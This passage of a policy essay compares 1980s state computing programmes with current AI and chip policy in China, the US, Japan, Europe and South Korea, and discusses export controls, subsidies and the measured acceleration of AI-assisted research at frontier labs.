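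The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, and three million of them would have more than three times the TPP of Huawei's entire output this year.

The controls' supporters have trouble explaining why Chinese models are so close to American ones. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold shortage should put China 14 to 17 months behind, if laboratories in both countries spend a similar share of their compute on their largest run. The average lag since 2023 has been seven months, and it has not clearly widened in four years of controls.

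Export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues. A developer with few chips can match a rival's test scores by putting most of those chips into one model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. RAND also argues that officials acted too late, so chips suited to inference kept flowing to China for months after warnings. Distillation, rented chips and published research probably explain much of the rest of China's progress. But if these are enough to keep China within months of the frontier, compute gives less of an advantage than supporters of the controls claim, at least as measured by tests.

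### The case that the controls build a protected market

Critics argue that the controls protect Huawei from foreign competition, as an import ban would. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now order from Huawei or its smaller rival Cambricon, and their engineers help to fix the software. Costs fall with experience, as they did in memory chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would earn billions from looser controls, lobbied President Trump for them on roughly these grounds. He told the Senate that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

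Some evidence supports this. Huawei's output is nearly doubling this year, and DeepSeek's models run on its chips. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst whom Tao quotes, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the shift to domestic chips, because firms that planned to use the H200 for inference must now revise their plans.

The main problem with the critics' argument that the controls give Huawei a protected market is that Huawei is short of memory and advanced factories, which more orders cannot supply quickly, rather than customers. While China is short of chips, an Nvidia chip sold there mostly adds to China's compute and takes little business away from Huawei. Critics also have trouble explaining why Chinese regulators pressed Chinese firms not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips when Washington allowed sales again in the summer of 2025. The Chinese government had been paying to build a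 domestic chip industry since well before 2022, so some of the protected market would exist whatever Washington did.

The controls on AI chips and on chipmaking tools also have different effects, though people often defend or attack them together. The chip controls give Huawei customers, but the controls on tools and memory limit how many of them it can serve. The critics' argument would be much stronger against a policy that restricted only AI chips.

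Orders for Huawei's chips may also do more to pay for better ones over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times Huawei's in 2028, as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. If that happens, Huawei's shortage will ease, and it may be able to fill more orders and spend the revenue on better chips. Epoch still expects Nvidia to lead in performance per chip until at least 2030, because Nvidia is improving too.

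## How do today's state AI programmes differ from those of the 1980s?

The largest state programmes in computing today pay for chip factories, while those of the 1980s paid mainly for research. Governments still fund AI research, and as a share of national income the new research programmes are about as big as the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing were. But private firms now spend so much more on AI that state money has little influence on how frontier models develop. The American government has also begun to take shares in the companies it supports.

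### China plans for the use of AI

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to keep up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of the industry, including more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for core AI businesses by 2030. The industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, by the government's count. Officials decide which businesses to count, so this total is weaker evidence of technical strength than the short lag between Chinese and American models.

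The state was less successful at choosing which firms would lead. In 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" of companies and assigned each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. Alibaba did become a strong developer of general models, a field the ministry had not assigned it. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which make some of the best open-weight models, were founded in 2023, mostly with private money.

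The chip industry received much larger sums. China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned firms supply most of the money. The fund's managers choose the investments and buy shares in companies such as SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC. They are supposed to make China less dependent on foreign chips and also earn a return. The fund ends its support by selling its shares, and the third round has a term of 15 years.

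Some of this effort went badly wrong. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency opened investigations into the fund's head, Ding Wenwu, and several people who managed its money. Local governments also made mistakes. HSMC, a Wuhan company with local state backing, planned a 128 billion yuan factory but ran out of money in 2020 and closed without producing a chip.

China's AI Plus policy aims to spread the use of AI. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes its target as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The State Council's August 2025 document applies the 90 per cent more narrowly, to the spread of AI devices and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Neither version specifies how much a firm must use AI to count, so local officials can report success quite easily. Ministries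 and local governments choose the projects. Some cities give firms vouchers that cover part of their compute bills, and Beijing expects state-owned companies to adopt AI early.

China's legislature passed the current five-year plan in March 2026. The plan runs to 2030 and promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Observers disagree about how bold it is. Shortly before the vote, Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* described an all-in embrace of AI that did not guarantee success. After the vote, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the government's tone on AI surprisingly subdued, given that Chinese developers made seven of the 28 highest-ranked models that month.

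Both views may be partly right, because the plan sets more ambitious goals for using AI than for inventing it. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the government wants large-scale commercial use in key sectors, while the draft plan promised only to "explore development paths" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. The emphasis on orderly development also fits a worry about provinces duplicating each other's efforts. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. Rebukes like that, or a local government running out of money, seem more likely to stop a Chinese project than any written rule.

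### America pays for factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories and $11 billion for research. The department chooses projects from companies' applications. It gives most weight to economic and national security, but considers whether the factory will find customers and whether the company can finish it. Any company that builds a qualifying chip factory can also claim a tax credit, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 per cent of the investment in 2025. The department does not select projects for the credit, and the credit's total cost has no fixed limit.

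By July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Each agreement has a schedule of milestones, such as finishing a building or reaching a level of production, and the company gets paid when it proves that it has reached one. Three kinds of date apply:

- If a company misses an anticipated date, it loses nothing.
- If it misses a due date, it loses that payment.
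- If it misses the clawback date for the whole project, the government can demand its money back.

Strategic Computing also had dated milestones, but its contractors had to meet them with technology that nobody had invented yet, whereas a company building a chip factory mostly knows what it has to do. By April 2026, 11 companies had reached 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by their anticipated dates. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind their anticipated dates.

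Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by then, about 42 per cent of what it had awarded. Intel received $7.865 billion of this under special terms. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22 per cent. That is not necessarily slow, since GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) reported that companies expected to finish their projects by 2033.

The most visible early result is in Arizona, where Taiwan's TSMC began making advanced chips in volume around the end of 2024. The CHIPS Act subsidy is only part of the explanation, because TSMC had announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, two years before the act. The company later greatly expanded its plans, and the grants and tax credit probably helped, as did the threat of tariffs and the demand for AI chips.

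Some of the newest awards have little to do with making chips. USA Rare Earth, for instance, received $277 million and a $1.3 billion loan for a mine, a processing plant and magnet factories. Commerce also has weak defences against fraud. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports that the department relied mainly on checks before each award and kept no documented profile of the programme's fraud risks.

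### What the government gave up for its Intel shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, buying 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. It paid with $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, all of which Intel had been awarded but not yet received. The government has no seat on the board and must vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

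In return, Commerce removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached. Under the new terms, Intel's six projects counted as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. Intel also no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. Earlier in 2025, it had postponed its large new factory in Ohio to around 2030.

President Trump has said that the government paid nothing for its Intel shares, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. The government would have owed Intel the grants anyway if the company had finished its factories, so it gave up the power to withhold the grants, which was the main way to make sure that the subsidy produced factories.

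The US government's stake in Intel has been profitable but volatile. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values it at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November, still 2.75 times the purchase price. Intel's data-centre revenue had grown 78 per cent in the latest quarter, so the share price is a poor guide to the company's performance, and a worse guide to whether the United States can make its own advanced chips.

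Documents from a shareholder's lawsuit describe how the government got these terms. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's board minutes show that the directors found the proposed terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants, and GAO's account of the payments fits that claim. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

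Commerce has since asked other companies, including USA Rare Earth, for shares in exchange for awards. These stakes give taxpayers part of any profit, but they also give officials a reason to favour those companies.

### The centre modelled on SEMATECH

Congress also ordered a new research consortium, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, written while Commerce was still planning the centre, called it the part of the act that most resembled SEMATECH, and set out what had made SEMATECH work. Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change SEMATECH's programme, and the government paid through grants with no fixed technical targets, so the members were free to change the consortium's mission in 1989. They also made bad choices, such as putting $75 million into GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuits onto wafers, which closed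 anyway.

Commerce gave $7.4 billion to a new non-profit organisation, Natcast, to run the centre. That is nearly four times what the government spent on SEMATECH, adjusted for inflation. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities when Commerce cancelled the award in August 2025, saying that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money, but $64.1 million had gone on leases and other closing costs, and GAO estimates that the change of approach wasted at least two years of planning.

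In all, the department cancelled $7.8 billion in research awards, out of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. By the summer of 2026 it had spent only about 5 per cent of the $11 billion. It now plans to run the centre itself, although in May its officials had not yet discussed this with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, which are all supposed to take part. It has made new awards of $900 million to three companies in return for shares. One will use a particle accelerator to make light for printing circuits.

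SEMATECH survived its members' early disputes, but a change of government ended Natcast, and companies will probably be slower to join the next such programme.

### Genesis and DARPA

The main American state programme for AI itself is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it, using its national laboratories and supercomputers. In February 2026 the department published 26 problems for AI to help solve, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). In July the government widened the programme to more than 15 agencies and announced over $5 billion in federal commitments. The list of problems now includes childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of weapons parts, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the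 Genesis Mission* (2026).

The first research grants are small, at about $1 million per project on average. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that the U.S. Department of Energy chose 278 projects and had $293 million available for research. The largest, according to the department, is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. Officials have compared Genesis to the Apollo programme, the comparison that John McCarthy objected to in 1983. In practice, Genesis is closer to what he wanted, since researchers propose their own ways to tackle the problems, although the department picked the problems first.

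Genesis mostly uses AI that companies have already developed, whereas Strategic Computing tried to develop AI itself. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including compute and access to their models.

The US programme in AI for science has a vague measure of success. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering, while the White House described it as doubling the country's research output. A government can raise output by spending more, but productivity rises only if researchers achieve more with the same money. There is no agreed way to measure output or productivity for science as a whole.

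At the same time, the president's budget request for 2026 would have cut other AI research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists $2.36 billion across all agencies in its AI category for 2025 and $1.83 billion in the 2026 request. Congress sets the final amounts, so the request is a better guide to the administration's priorities than to actual spending.

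DARPA spent $322 million on AI research in 2024 and an estimated $324 million in 2025. In 2025 prices, its 1987 budgets come to about $290 million for all of Strategic Computing and about $130 million for AI and robotics. DARPA now spends more than twice as much on AI as it did in 1987, but it is a far smaller part of the field. Its managers still choose the projects and use Heilmeier's questions. They normally plan each programme in stages over a few years, which gives them regular chances to stop it.

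### Japan returns to chips

Japan's motive has changed since the 1980s. Ma and Chan (2025), in *Japan’s long return to artificial intelligence*, attribute its renewed interest in AI to a desire for economic resilience as much as technological relevance. The biggest project is Rapidus, a company set up in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced type, in Hokkaido by 2027. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, MITI's successor, chose to back this one company. IBM supplies the basic process and trains Rapidus's engineers.

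By the end of 2025 Japan's government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus and planned to raise that to about 2.9 trillion, or $19 billion, by March 2028. Eight large firms, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded the company with a total of only 7.3 billion yen. They and others have invested more since, but the state is still by far the largest funder. Ministry officials and outside experts review Rapidus's progress before each year's funding, so the government could stop funding it after any review, though that would become harder as the total grew.

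In July 2025 Rapidus made its first working 2-nanometre transistors. Its main difficulty, like ICOT's, will be finding buyers. Rapidus has an advantage over ICOT because there is clear demand for 2-nanometre chips. But customers can already buy them from TSMC, which has decades of experience in making chips with few faults.

The ministry started a programme for domestic AI models, called GENIAC, in 2024. A panel selects Japanese developers, and the state pays part of their compute costs for rounds of about six months. The short rounds make it easy to drop a developer, but they suit small, specialised models better than a serious attempt to build a frontier model. At the end of 2025 the government was planning a much larger effort, worth about 1 trillion yen over five years, to help companies build a big Japanese model.

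### Europe and South Korea

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030, with a headline €43 billion of public and private money. National governments choose and pay for most of the factories, but the European Commission must approve the subsidies. The EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the target was very unlikely to be met, since the Commission forecast a share of only 11.7 per cent. That year Intel cancelled a planned factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered almost €10 billion. For AI, the Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Groups of companies compete for them, and a €20 billion fund will help pay. The gigafactories are meant to give European developers computing power within Europe, so how much those developers use them would be a better measure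 of success than the number of chips installed.

South Korea has the clearest rule for when to stop supporting a team. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI. The programme is worth about 530 billion won ($380 million) and provides compute, data and help with staff. The target is 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry planned to test the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including that of Naver, the country's largest internet company. Few governments in this history have removed such a prominent firm so quickly. The drawback is that a team that fears elimination has good reason to prepare for the test, as Martin Marietta did with its driverless vehicle.

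### The programmes then and now

The table converts public funding into 2025 dollars, using the exchange rates of the time and American consumer prices. It also compares each programme's total with one year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The sums for the newer programmes are mostly promises. The American figures leave out the tax credit for chip factories.

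| Programme | Public money | Share of one year's GDP | Private money alongside | Technical bet | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | $0.9 billion | 0.015% | Staff lent by firms | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Ten-year term, extended by one year |
| Strategic Computing | $2.7 billion | 0.02% | Some contractors matched DARPA's money | AI software on new parallel computers | None |
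| SEMATECH | $2 billion | 0.013% | Slightly more than the public share | Better chip production | Five years of funding, later extended to 1996 |
| China's chip fund, three rounds | $117 billion | 0.7% | Investors in the firms it backs | Chinese chips of every main type | Sale of the fund's shares |
| CHIPS Act | $50 billion | 0.16% | Most of the cost of the factories | Advanced factories on American soil | Due dates and clawback, removed for Intel |
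| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | 0.016% | Over $800 million, partly in compute and services | Existing AI as a tool for science | Grants expire, but the mission has no end date |
| Rapidus | $19 billion by 2028 | 0.5% | A small fraction of the total | 2-nanometre chips by 2027 | Review before each year's money |
| South Korean models | $0.4 billion | 0.02% | Firms' own staff and compute | Korean models close to the frontier | Weakest teams dropped at each test |

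Relative to GDP, today's state AI programmes are about the same size as those of the 1980s. The four programmes aimed at AI itself, two old and two new, each cost between 0.015 and 0.02 per cent of a year's GDP. Spending on chips has grown far more. Relative to GDP, the CHIPS Act is about 12 times the size of SEMATECH, and Rapidus is almost 40 times its size. This is in large part because a leading chip factory now costs $20 billion or more, up from about $100 million in the mid-1980s.

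The new programmes also differ in how they end. Most of the chip programmes let officials withhold money, reclaim it or sell shares, options that MITI and DARPA rarely planned for. A government can also cancel its own safeguards, as Intel's case shows.

### Strategic Computing against one year of data centres

Strategic Computing's $1 billion would be about $2.7 billion in 2025 prices, adjusted for American consumer price inflation since 1988, the middle of the programme.

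The five big American technology firms plan to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX. Together, the five firms could spend as much as about 300 times the whole cost of Strategic Computing in a single year.

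The comparison is rough, because some of Amazon's money goes on warehouses and some of SpaceX's on rockets. Spending on equipment also differs from research grants, which mostly pay for people. But even if only a quarter of the $828 billion were for AI, it would be more than 75 times the cost of Strategic Computing. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that four of the five firms had already spent over $515 billion by October.

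### How far can a state still steer AI?

In the 1980s one official could redirect American AI research. When Jack Schwartz cut DARPA's yearly spending on AI and robotics by $16 million, expert systems lost support across the country's universities. Adjusted for inflation, that cut would be about $45 million today, which the five firms spend in roughly half an hour. DARPA's choices still matter for universities and for military problems with no commercial market, but they would have little effect on the leading companies.

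More money would not necessarily help a government steer those companies either, because they do not always lack money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft reduced its plans for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Firms in that position need electricity, chips and building permits. Governments control or influence all of these, so a decision about power lines or export licences can influence the firms more than a grant.

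State money matters most to firms that private investors have doubts about. Intel gave the US government a tenth of its shares for $8.9 billion because it was short of cash and customers, and the same sum would not have persuaded Microsoft to do so. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus depends so heavily on the state that the government can set its direction, and taxpayers carry most of the risk. In China, the state can directly influence how AI is used, since it owns many of the hospitals, schools and banks that would buy it.

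A government could still match the private firms, but it would have to spend roughly as much on AI as the United States spends on defence, about $1 trillion a year. The five firms' spending in 2026 is approaching that amount, and no government has announced anything near it.

The balance could also change if private spending fell. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, using Bloomberg's figures). All except Microsoft spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. If investors lost patience, governments would face pressure to rescue some of these projects and could demand shares or conditions in return, as the United States did with Intel.

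## Do the lessons carry over to competition over AI today?

The earlier programmes can teach today's governments something, but the record is thin. It consists of perhaps a dozen cases, which people remember because they were expensive, caused a scare or ended badly. By the count Ray cites, about 20 national programmes followed Japan's announcement in 1981, yet people who argue from that period usually mention two or three. We also can't know what would have happened without each programme, such as what Japan's chip makers would have sold without MITI or what British firms would have done without Alvey. Studies that compare many industries avoid part of this problem, but they mostly cover established products.

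### One ministry, two verdicts

Two MITI projects show how easily famous cases can mislead. The ministry ran the VLSI Project, which developed chips, until 1980. Two years later it launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a reasoning computer, with many of the same firms. Most people call the first a triumph and the second a failure.

| | VLSI Project | Fifth Generation project |
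|---|---|---|
| Target | Denser versions of chips already on sale | A kind of computer nobody had built |
| Buyers | Computer and electronics makers | None yet |
| Firms' role | Five rivals did most of the work in their own laboratories | Firms lent staff and worked under contract |
| State money | About 28 billion yen in loans, 40 per cent of the budget | 54 billion yen, the whole budget |
| Length | 4 years | 11 years |

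Any row of this table could explain why the two projects had different results. A planner might conclude that a state should back only products whose design is known, that the buyers matter, or that rival firms should do the work themselves and put in their own money. The two projects fit all of these conclusions equally well, so comparing them doesn't show which is right.

MITI's other projects help a little in judging which conditions mattered most. SIGMA, its attempt to automate programming, brought in 194 companies and sold almost nothing, so getting many firms to take part is not enough. The pattern recognition work of the 1970s did lead to products, and its firms already knew how they would use the results. This suggests that having buyers mattered most. Having a known target explains less than it seems to, because ICOT had a checkable target for speed and met it, but nobody knew whether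 a fast reasoning machine would be useful.

The verdicts on past programmes are also less certain than they seem. The VLSI Project is considered a success because Japanese firms later won market share, but they might have won it anyway, given their good factories and steady orders from television makers. If they had lost the memory market for some unrelated reason, people might now describe the same laboratory, with its 1,000 patent applications, as a waste.

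The Fifth Generation project has the opposite problem. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that critics blame it for missing commercial results it never sought. Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2024), credits the project with training many people in universities and companies, but says that the AI boom of the time ended when the limits of practical use became clear. If historians judged both projects by the people they trained, the gap between them would be much smaller.

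### Garvey's lessons from the first AI arms race

Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, treats Japan's announcement as the start of an AI arms race that lasted over a decade, and draws policy lessons from it for today's contest between the United States and China. Two lessons follow from Garvey's account. Officials should ask who gains from an alarm before they fund a response, because American computer experts had much to gain from fear of Japan. A country can also run a large AI programme openly, for public purposes, without threatening anyone.

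The first lesson has limits, because one false alarm is only weak evidence that the next will be false. In 1981 foreigners reacted to a list of goals, whereas Chinese AI models already exist, anyone can test the open-weight ones, and the best of them trail American models by months. Asking who gains from an alarm is still worthwhile, but it can't replace looking at what the rival has built.

Openness is also riskier than it was. ICOT gave away its programs, but hardly anyone outside the project had a machine that could run them. A published frontier model runs on hardware that many companies and governments own, and they can use it for military purposes or to find weaknesses in other people's software.

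### Ding on who uses a technology best

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, thinks that people who study technological rivalry should focus on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which can raise productivity in nearly every industry but take decades to do so. Most of them look instead at which country invents new products and dominates new industries. In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* he compares the two approaches across three periods: Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge in the late twentieth century.

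*From Laboratory to Hegemony*, FAI's review of Ding's book, points out that Japan is the most useful of these cases for his argument because the challenger failed. Japan led in consumer electronics and important chips, so it should have overtaken the United States if dominating new industries were enough. Ding told The Wire China that Japan nonetheless "fell far behind in terms of computerization rates" and never sustained fast enough productivity growth. His explanation is that America trained a wider base of engineers with the skills to use computers in ordinary firms.

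Japan's slowdown has other explanations. Share and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and weak banks kept lending to failing firms for years afterwards. Slow computerisation may have been partly a result of these troubles. Japan also had about half as many people as the United States, so its economy could have overtaken the American one only if each person produced about twice as much as an American. Three cases are too few to separate the causes, as are MITI's two projects.

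Ding's argument carries over better than most, because it concerns a whole economy and doesn't depend on who pays for the research. It suggests paying less attention to test scores and more to how many firms use AI well. On that view, China's AI Plus policy is right to emphasise use, although its 90 per cent target is a poor measure of it. China also has four times America's population, so unlike Japan it could become the larger economy even with much lower output per person.

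Ding assumes that a new technology spreads slowly and that followers can get it. Japan could buy American computers freely, but a country that cannot buy enough AI chips may fall behind in using AI even if it has the skills.

### A new Manhattan Project?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the new programme's proposed purpose as "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability."

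The comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo fits AI better now than it did in 1983, when McCarthy objected to anything like the moon programme. Both projects started from physics that scientists largely understood, and their managers could divide the remaining work into engineering jobs. AI developers now have a method that works, so part of their task is engineering too.

Funding is the weakest reason for a national AI project. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of America's GDP in their most expensive years. The same share today would be about $125 billion, less than a sixth of what five technology firms may spend on infrastructure in 2026. A government could add more by using its authority to get power lines built quickly, impose secrecy, and combine the chips of competing firms for one very large training run.

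*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, defeats itself. Supporters of the race believe that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over other states. If China's leaders believe that too, they have strong reason to sabotage or attack a rival's project before it succeeds. Racing also makes the builders more likely to lose control of the AI. The paper argues instead for an international regime that includes China, with safety standards, checks on compliance, and controls on compute.

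The argument is strongest against a single, visible, government-run project. It is weaker against competition between many firms for ordinary economic gains, where no one moment looks like the last chance to intervene. This difference is also a reason not to replace the present competition with a national project.

### What has changed since the 1980s

In 1983 nobody knew how to build a machine that could understand speech and reason about a battlefield, even with another billion dollars. Today developers can usually get a more capable model by using more compute, more data and more training. This weakens the lesson most people take from ICOT and Strategic Computing, that governments shouldn't put large sums into AI before the basic discoveries have been made. The lesson still partly holds, because developers can't predict which abilities will improve or how reliable they will be.

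The memory-chip rivalry may be the closest precedent for today's AI competition. Both depend on factories, yields and a few equipment suppliers. A state short of chips can estimate what it lacks, whereas ICOT could not have estimated how many rules a machine needed for common sense.

The second change is that private firms now pay for most of the work. Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). The companies answer to investors, so a government can learn little from past grants and milestones about how to influence them. Alvey and SEMATECH are more relevant because they show how firms steer a public programme towards their own needs.

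China also depends less on America than Japan did. Japan relied on American forces for its defence and on American customers for its exports. When Washington demanded price floors and a share of the Japanese chip market, Tokyo agreed, and MITI pressed Japanese firms to comply. China does not rely on America for its defence, and it relies less on American customers than Japan did. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips again in 2025, Chinese regulators told firms not to buy them. A trade agreement like the one of 1986 is therefore hard to imagine between America and China.

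The Soviet Union was a military rival, as China is, but it traded little with the United States and lagged by many years in computing. Japan was not a military rival. No earlier case combines a military rival, close trade and a technical gap of only a few months, so lessons from either country leave out part of today's competition.

### When AI helps to build AI

The most serious reason to doubt that the old lessons still apply is that AI, unlike memory chips, now does part of the research that improves it. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some economic models predict years of progress in a few months once AI agents automate the research. A seven-month lead, which would have mattered little in DRAM, might then decide the competition.

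Both leading American companies now publish measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

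OpenAI's figures show that its agents do some research tasks much better than others. In October they finished 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code. In September the company said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" and aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

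METR has made the most thorough outside measurement. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It thinks AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

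There are reasons for caution. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to tests. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

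### Would a faster pace make a lead decisive?

Doubling the pace of progress does not by itself make a short lead permanent. Suppose a leading laboratory is seven months ahead, and any laboratory doubles its pace once its models are good enough to help. In the seven months after the leader reaches that point, it makes 14 months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, while the follower makes seven. The gap grows from seven months' worth of progress to 14. Then the follower's models reach the same level, its pace doubles too, and the gap stops growing. The follower is still seven months behind on the calendar.

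The lead would not be decisive by itself, but it could become so if the pace of progress keeps rising, so that each month's head start is worth more than the last. It could also become decisive if the follower has equally good models but too little compute to run them as researchers and test the ideas they produce. The second possibility is the stronger argument for export controls on chips, since America has roughly seven times China's compute.

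Knowledge may also spread more slowly in AI than it did in the chip industry, where a firm learned a third as much from a rival's production as from its own. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, competitors can't train on that model's answers.

Bottlenecks work in the other direction. If writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, so it is only about 1.6 times faster overall. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the constraint. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity was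 unclear. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of this point. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

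Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away. He notes that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters who expected slower progress have recently been wrong, which is a reason to take the faster scenario seriously. But the tasks that AI has not taken over may be the hardest, and a trend based on the easier tasks would then mislead, as it misled the planners of the 1980s.

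Even a large technical lead must be turned into other kinds of power before it can decide a contest between states. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that people who warn of a Chinese lead assert that this will happen without showing it, and leave out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and that did not settle its contest with the Soviet Union. An AI that could do nearly all research and run weapons might be more decisive, but its effects would still depend on factories and armies, which take years to change.

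### DeepSeek and the race story

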